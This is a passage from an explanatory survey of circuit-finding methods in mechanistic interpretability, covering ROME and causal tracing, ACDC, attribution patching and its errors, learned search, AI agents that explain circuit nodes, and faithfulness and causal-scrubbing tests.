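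Tracing results were a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also tried a task closer to causal tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

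*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers an explanation. ROME's change to the output matrix closely resembles an intervention on one direction in the MLP's activations. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the paper found such interventions with nearly the same effects as ROME's edits. Removing the interventions' disconnected parts brought all the rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route through an MLP that doesn't store the fact. Its success doesn't show where the original fact was stored, though this isn't a fault in the edit, whose purpose is to change the model. The result from Hase and colleagues also doesn't show that causal tracing located the facts wrongly.

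### One node with several functions

A name taken from one task may describe only one use of a node. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 help the model detect a repeated name in the "John and Mary" circuit, and they pass on the start year in the greater-than circuit. Their usual behaviour as induction heads may explain both uses. The greater-than prompt ends in "17", and the earlier "17" was followed by "32", so an induction head should attend to "32" and raise the score of "32". The heads may do the same computation in both circuits, even though later nodes use the result differently.

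In other cases, even a general label may not be enough. Most of the 13 MLPs that Lieberum and colleagues identified strongly raise one or two letters when those letters are correct, but have little effect, or even a harmful one, when another letter is correct. The label "raises the correct letter" describes the group better than it describes any one MLP. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label for the same reason.

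A function can also be spread over several nodes. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on individual heads in layer 8, none could change the answer by itself. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed less than 20% of answers, while the layer's whole attention output changed about 48%. Calling either head "the name-position head" would hide the fact that it depends on the others.

A useful description of a node should specify when the node acts, what it reads and what it changes, in enough detail to predict new cases. The label "Negative Name Mover" doesn't help us predict what head 10.7 does in the sentence with the Adobe passwords. If we describe the head as doing "copy suppression", we can predict which word it will attend to, which logit it will lower, and that it will do less when earlier nodes stop predicting a repeated word.

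McDougall and colleagues tested that last prediction by ablating the Name Movers in the "John and Mary" task. The weaker suppression by heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Some of the heads' response remained even after the part of their input that directly raises the predicted word's logit was removed. The description was therefore incomplete, because the heads must also use other information from the Name Movers.

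## The cost of manual search and what has been automated

Searching by hand takes both computer time and human time. The computer time is easy to count for GPT-2 small, and the table shows how many patched runs a researcher needs to test every item of a given kind once on 100 prompts.

| What the researcher patches | Number in GPT-2 small | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each head | 144 | 14,400 |
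| Each head and MLP at each of 17 positions | 2,652 | 265,200 |
| Each pair of heads | 10,296 | about 1 million |
| Each edge | about 32,000 | about 6.4 million |

Path patching takes two runs per edge, one to record what the receiver would get and one to measure the effect. The clean and corrupted runs add only 200 to each total because every patch reuses their stored activations.

GPT-2 small processes a short sentence quickly, and a GPU can handle many sentences at once, so even millions of runs are feasible. The computation needed rises steeply with model size, because a larger model has more nodes and each run takes longer. CodeLlama-7b, a 2023 model for writing code, has 1,024 heads and about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so one sweep over its heads takes roughly 400 times as much computation as a sweep over GPT-2 small's.

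### The work between sweeps

In their study of the "John and Mary" sentences, Wang and colleagues needed about seven sweeps of path patching for their search. With 100 prompts, that is at most about 200,000 runs, so computation probably didn't limit them.

But they couldn't have queued all seven sweeps in advance, because they needed each result to decide where to look next. Between sweeps, they studied attention patterns, wrote new prompts, tested weights and worked out what each group of heads was doing. They still left out several checks for lack of time.

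The hours this work takes are hard to estimate. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, write that circuit studies have typically required several researchers and a lot of time, but they don't give a figure. Conmy and colleagues credit the early results to "considerable effort and intuition" and report only machine time for their own method.

### ACDC

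The method that Conmy and colleagues developed, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the repeated patching. The researcher supplies the graph, the clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in place, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted run.
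3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit.
4. If removing the edge has raised the divergence by less than $\tau$, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

In symbols, the algorithm removes an edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that edge. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. An edge whose removal raises it to 0.23 goes. If removing the next edge would raise it from 0.23 to 0.30, that edge stays. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

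Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, it can't affect the output, so the algorithm can skip everything that feeds only into it. This saves a lot of runs compared with testing all 32,000 edges.

Each decision also depends on earlier ones. If two nodes are the inputs to an OR gate, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still supplies the signal, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer they built to contain an OR gate. ACDC returned a working circuit that contained only one of the two inputs, and the order of testing determined which one.

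ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they connected nodes from all five groups in that circuit.

Conmy and colleagues' coded version of the hand-found circuit had 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three quarters of it. Some of the missing edges may not matter, because the researchers had to connect whole groups of nodes to each other and added connections from the early MLPs as a compromise. The next section discusses whether a hand-found circuit is a fair standard.

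### How much the settings matter

Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with different metrics and replacement values. For each combination, they tried many thresholds and scored how well ACDC separated the edges in the published circuit from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Metric | Replacement values | Docstring | Greater-than | "John and Mary" |
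|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Task's own metric | Corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| Task's own metric | Zero | 0.929 | 0.491 | 0.447 |

KL divergence with corrupted prompts did best on all three tasks, but the run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between valid and invalid endings. Over the full range of thresholds, that setting scored 0.461 on greater-than, slightly worse than guessing. ACDC can therefore find a good circuit at one threshold, but the result doesn't show that a researcher without a published circuit for comparison would know which threshold to use.

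In the "John and Mary" task, the choice of threshold affected which heads ACDC found. At a threshold of 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all in the published circuit, but missed the Negative Name Movers. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found the Negative Name Movers, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that Wang and colleagues had not reported. These extra heads could be false positives or real parts of the circuit that the manual search missed.

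The nine-head run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, using 50 prompts and a simpler graph that did not separate each head's queries, keys and values. Some runs that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours.

Computing time also limited the choice of graph. For the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues didn't split nodes by position, because the prompts were long and the search would have been much slower. An earlier manual study had found that one head does different jobs at two positions, and ACDC couldn't show this on the simpler graph. It did show how another head, which the manual study had added only to improve performance, connects to the rest of the circuit.

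### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of the patched runs by estimating their results. Nanda introduced it in 2023, based on earlier work at Anthropic. The idea is that a small change to an activation should change the output roughly in proportion. For a node with activation $z$ and a metric $m$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_z m,$$

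where $\nabla_z m$ is the gradient in the corrupted run. It gives the rate at which $m$ changes when each number in $z$ changes slightly and everything else that comes before or alongside the node stays the same.

For each pair of prompts, attribution patching needs two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, to get the clean and corrupted activations. It also needs one backward pass, which works back from the output to compute the gradients for all activations at once. After that, each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

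A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 100 prompt pairs take the equivalent of about 400 runs, whether the researcher wants scores for 144 heads or 32,000 edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact sweep over heads takes 36 times as much compute, and the exact sweep over edges takes 16,000 times as much. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher can avoid many exact runs by patching whole layers or heads first and splitting only the important ones.

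The estimate is exact if everything after the node is linear. Suppose instead that the later layers compute the metric $z^2$ from a single activation $z$, with $z = 1$ in the corrupted run and $z = 3$ in the clean run. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at $z = 1$ is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching gives $2 \times 2 = 4$, half the true effect.

Nanda found that the approximation worked fairly well for small parts of the residual stream, such as the output of one head, but badly for the whole stream. He recommends using it to decide what to investigate, then patching the highest-ranked nodes exactly. With this approach, missed nodes are a bigger problem than false alarms, because exact patching can expose a false alarm but won't be run on a node that the estimate ranks near the bottom.

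### When the estimates are wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in five families of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They start from the standard expansion of the true effect. If the patch changes the activation by $\delta$, then

$$\text{effect} = \nabla_z m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the example with $z^2$, the second term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, exactly the missing half.

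This curvature comes mainly from the layers after the node. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimate made it far worse.

They then compared the estimates with exact patching for the five nodes with the largest true effects on each task. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The one-step correction adds the second term. The five-step correction divides the patch into five smaller changes and recalculates both terms for each.

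| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "John and Mary" | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, "John and Mary" | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "John and Mary" | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the gradient changed so much during the patch that adding one more term overshot. The errors on the facts and greater-than tasks may also depend on how the prompts were corrupted, because Zhang and Wang replaced an early token with a random one instead of using closely matched prompts.

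Errors of this size often leave the ranking mostly intact. For the "John and Mary" sentences in GPT-2, the 20 highest attribution patching estimates included 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. They missed head 4.11, which ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate was less than a quarter of its true effect. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but it is one of the two Previous Token Heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

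To find such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the missing second term by the size of the original estimate. The ratio is 1 in the $z^2$ example and 1.32 for head 4.11. In Pythia-410M, flagging every node with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But 40% of all nodes had a ratio that high, and only 36% of those had estimates wrong by more than half.

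The correction also takes a lot of compute. One backward pass gives the ordinary estimates for every node, but the second term needs a separate calculation for each node. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. Patching that head exactly takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so for whole heads, patching doubtful nodes exactly seems better than correcting their estimates. Using the ratio to find those nodes also takes a lot of compute, since it requires the same second term.

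Guided-AP, a newer method that Zhang and Wang describe, uses exact patching from the start. It patches a few nodes exactly, learns how the estimates for those nodes tend to be wrong, and uses this to adjust the estimates for the other nodes.

Some researchers have gone back to exact patching. *Failure by Interference*, the study of how models balance parentheses, first used gradient-based estimates, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the models' behaviour well enough. The researchers then patched attention heads exactly and kept every MLP in the circuit, because testing the MLP neurons too would have taken too much compute. A sweep over the heads of CodeLlama-7b with their 350 prompts takes 358,400 patched runs for each version of the task. Exact patching produced better circuits, but the researchers could not tell which neurons mattered.

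### Learning how to search

ACDC and attribution patching start the search from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a neural network to do the search, so that what it learned from some behaviours could help with others. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions that each remove one or more edges from GPT-2 small, and receives higher rewards for small circuits that still match the full model's predictions.

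Khadka trained the network on four versions each of the "John and Mary", greater-than and docstring tasks, twelve behaviours in all. The network then found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training, though some additional training on each behaviour improved the circuits.

The table compares it with ACDC and EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. (In the $z^2$ example, the gradients at 1, 2 and 3 average 4, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 8.) Each entry is the number of edges the method needed to reach a score of 0.9, where 1 means the same predictions as the full model and 0 means every edge is corrupted.

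| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| "He" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. It needed between about 3,400 and 19,900 forward passes for each, compared with about 2,500 for the learned search. But that figure leaves out around 600,000 passes to train the network and another 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour. (These counts aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because each pass seems to cover the whole set of prompts.)

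The learned search also depends on attribution patching. It starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has left out. Khadka excluded induction because a good circuit for it would have required about 16,000 candidate edges. At present, the learned search is mainly evidence that search skills can transfer between behaviours.

### AI agents that explain nodes

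After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each node does. They have begun to give this work to AI agents, language models that can run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and gave it six circuits that people had already found and explained. The agent received 20 prompts for each task and studied one node at a time. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations. In each round, it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per node. Claude then grouped the nodes that seemed to do the same job.

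The agent often wrote its own prompts. In the "John and Mary" task, it tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether a head responded only to people. In a simpler baseline, Claude was given a fixed set of results for each node and asked for an explanation in a single pass.

Another model, GPT-5, judged how well the explanations matched those in the published studies. The agent and the single-pass baseline did about equally well, and both came fairly close to the human explanations without consistently matching them.

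Haklay and colleagues also scored the groups of heads without using the published explanations. They swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change the predictions little. The score is high when heads are more interchangeable with heads in their own group than with heads in other groups. Its maximum is 1, and values below 0 mean that many heads would fit better in another group.

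| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "John and Mary", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than people. The human groupings also scored fairly low, so either the heads in each published group do only roughly the same job, or swapping weights is an imperfect test of whether two heads do the same job.

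### Memorised answers and doubtful labels

A model may match a published explanation from memory rather than from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "John and Mary" circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles. The list was mostly right, though it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and usually avoided the published terms, so its explanations alone gave little sign that it might be relying on memory.

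Haklay and colleagues mixed real experimental results with shuffled ones to see how much the systems relied on their experiments. Performance barely changed with moderate noise but fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain the systems' performance. The results with moderate noise are harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have seen the pattern in the data.

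The published explanation can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The comparison with the published explanation would have counted an accurate description of the head as an error.

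### Agents on circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small transformers that researchers had built to follow known programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and finding matching items. Each of the 163 nodes has a known role, and the circuits are obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

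Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a node, proposes an explanation, and writes and runs code to test it. If the test refutes the explanation, the agent tries again, with up to three attempts in total. They ran it with four language models. Two people rated the test plans for a sample of 17 nodes from 0 (the plan tests none of the claim) to 2 (it tests the whole claim).

| Model | Nodes in the right category | Quality of node descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks described correctly | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors |
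|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The agents were weakest at causal validation. The three strongest models nearly always proposed explanations that fitted their observations (an average rating of 1.94 out of 2), but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often failed to run them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably, though it often tested only part of its claim. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may underestimate what agents can do now.

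An agent can also get the right answer without testing it, and scoring only the final description would not reveal this. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the transformer.

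The importance of causal tests became clearer on a natural model, Llama-3-8B. Khan and colleagues used HyVE to explain ten nodes from a published study of how the model adds three numbers. The logit lens suggests that some of these nodes write the answer, but they have little causal effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight nodes correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions on the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated logit-lens results as evidence of a causal role.

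### What people still have to decide

Each tool removes some of the manual work, but the researcher still makes many of the choices that determine what a search can find.

| Tool | Work it takes over | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Choosing which edge to test next and whether to keep it | The behaviour, prompts, graph, metric, replacement values and threshold |
| Attribution patching | Running a separate patch for every node or edge | The behaviour, prompts, graph, metric, and which estimates to check exactly |
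| Learned search | Working out how to prune the graph for each new behaviour | The behaviour, prompts, graph, number of candidate edges and target score |
| AI agents in these two studies | Proposing what a node does, and writing prompts or code to test it | The circuit to explain, and whether the tests justify the explanation |

Choosing the prompts may be the most important step that people still do by hand. Like exact patching, ACDC and attribution patching can't detect nodes whose activations are the same on both prompts, so a faster search can't make up for a poorly chosen pair. Conmy and colleagues suggest automating the choice of corrupted prompts as future work. Automated searches can also return different circuits when the prompts or settings change, so people have to decide which result to trust.

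An early project with ACDC combined manual and automated work. Chris Mathwin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". They wrote 100 prompts and paired them with versions that began "That person". They also decided which positions to treat separately, including the name and the word "is". ACDC then found an important route through the MLP in layer 7 at "is", even though that word doesn't indicate Dave's gender. Mathwin and colleagues still examined the attention patterns in ordinary runs and used path patching to check that the model relied on that route.

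## Testing whether the nodes found account for the behaviour

A search by hand produces a list of nodes that each had some effect when patched. To find out whether these nodes together explain the behaviour, researchers keep them, ablate the rest of the model, and compare the result with the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this comparison, and later work has mostly adopted or modified them.

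### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $F(M \setminus K)$ is the average for the full model with only the nodes in $K$ ablated. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so the two still behave alike after losing the same nodes.
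- Minimality: for every node $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so every node matters in at least one situation.

Suppose a model contains two identical chains of nodes, either of which can produce the behaviour. $F$ is 1 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
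|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both chains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both chains and an irrelevant node | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose two chains of nodes can each produce the behaviour alone, and the proposed circuit includes only the first. The circuit scores 1, the same as the full model, so a faithfulness test can't detect that the second chain is missing. A completeness test can detect it by ablating the first chain in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the full model still scores 1 because of the second chain.

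With both chains in the circuit, ablating one node has no effect, so the node might seem unnecessary. Minimality therefore allows the researcher to ablate a set $K$ of other nodes first. Once the second chain is ablated, ablating any node in the first lowers the score from 1 to 0. Ablating the irrelevant node doesn't change the score for any choice of $K$.

### How the indirect object circuit scored

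The 26-head circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87%.

Completeness was harder to test because a set of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, and each would require running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues could only try a sample. They found small gaps for ten random subsets and for each class of heads.

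They then used a greedy search to look for subsets on which the circuit would fail. Starting with nothing removed, each step considered ten random heads and removed the one with the largest effect. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is also 87% of the original logit difference, although here a higher percentage is worse. One of the sets it found contained two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because such sets mixed several classes of head, they gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

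Minimality is easier to pass because one well-chosen $K$ per head is enough. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. With the other two Duplicate Token Heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowered the score from 1.90 to 0.60. For two Backup Name Movers, the largest change the researchers found was a fall from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion also ignores the direction of the change, so head 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two Name Movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

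Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on that criterion alone it beat the 26-head circuit. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the simpler circuit, probably because it still had its backup heads. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. Together, these tests suggest that the 26-head circuit is more complete than the simpler one but still far from complete.

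### Six choices behind one percentage

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Grain of the graph | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons or sparse features |
| Component to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
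| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A researcher can test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it in a clean run, or by restoring only the circuit in a corrupted run. In both cases the researcher hopes to see the normal answer, but the tests aren't equivalent. In the second, the restored nodes also send clean information to nodes outside the circuit, which may carry it to the output by a route that the circuit leaves out.

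Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of specific connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This left every connection among the 26 heads in place, including those not in their diagram.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of means | Lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
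| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the means | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This version of the test most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The last row fits Franco and colleagues' later finding that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two name orders.

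The change was even larger for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt about another athlete, but was far higher when they used means instead. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacements pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. With means, even a completely ablated model got about 33%, the same as guessing. The original study had only tried to find where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% doesn't refute it.

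### Two ways to average

Even with the same ablation, the score depends on how the researcher averages over prompts. Here are two prompts with invented logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.5 | 125% |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%, which suggests that the circuit is missing a third of the behaviour. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 125%, which suggests that the circuit overshoots by a quarter.

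Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave a substantially higher score for the same circuit. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers one name over the other. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt scores 10,000%, and a few real prompts scored even higher.

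But these extreme cases don't explain all the variation. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the 87% partly reflects overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues investigated which test is right when different tests give different scores. They used one of the tiny transformers from Conmy and colleagues' tests. Its weights came from a known program, and at each position it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

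In this model, the correct circuit depends on which type of ablation defines it. One edge runs from the input to an attention head, and the head uses only the token positions that the edge carries. Zero ablation removes these positions and breaks the model, so the edge is part of the circuit. Resample ablation changes nothing because every input has the same positions, so the circuit it defines doesn't include the edge.

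Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits using zero ablation but searched for them using corrupted prompts, and this mismatch caused the earlier failures. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and scored edges throughout, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuits of both tiny transformers perfectly.

They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". With zero ablation, a circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences also has to compute that a name should come next. When ablated activations are replaced with means from similar sentences, those means already carry that information, and the circuit only has to select the name. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these tasks the circuit is supposed to explain. There is less freedom in choosing what to ablate. If a circuit is described as edges at particular positions,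 the test should ablate the other edges and positions.

This also matters when researchers use hand-found circuits to judge automated searches. A search that made no mistakes may still score badly because it used a different ablation from the original researchers.

### Tests with a pass mark

A faithfulness score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed statistical tests that do, including three strict ones:

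- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing most irrelevant edges. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

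They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Prompts where it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same output | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| "John and Mary" | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
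| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, while the appendix shows that fewer than half of the circuit's edges passed.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would therefore pass, but one that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

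The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the "John and Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. So when ACDC left out three quarters of the greater-than circuit, many of the missing edges may have been unnecessary. A published circuit isn't a reliable standard for judging a search method, even if the search uses the same ablation.

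The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The "John and Mary" and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. For each of the four circuits from trained models, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside it.

Damage can still be a misleading measure. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating just the "John and Mary" or greater-than circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched all the heads in GPT-2 small. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation.

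### Testing what each node is supposed to do

None of these tests checks whether the descriptions of the nodes are right. The nodes in the circuit run normally, so the circuit would still keep 87% of the logit difference if someone swapped the labels "Name Mover" and "Duplicate Token".

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a test that also covers descriptions of what the nodes compute. The researcher writes down which nodes matter, what each one computes and which inputs it uses. The method then replaces activations in every way that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the description is correct.

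Suppose a model reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results with OR, and node C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, choosing a random permitted input for each replacement, and makes all the replacements in the same run.

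It then measures how much of the model's performance survives:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $L$ is an average loss (lower is better) and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the model's loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checks the nesting. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding an account of how the third head gets its information instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

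In a two-layer language model, the standard explanation of induction heads recovered 35%. A revised explanation, which allowed the heads to match longer phrases and use additional routes, recovered 86%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw a similar improvement with path patching.

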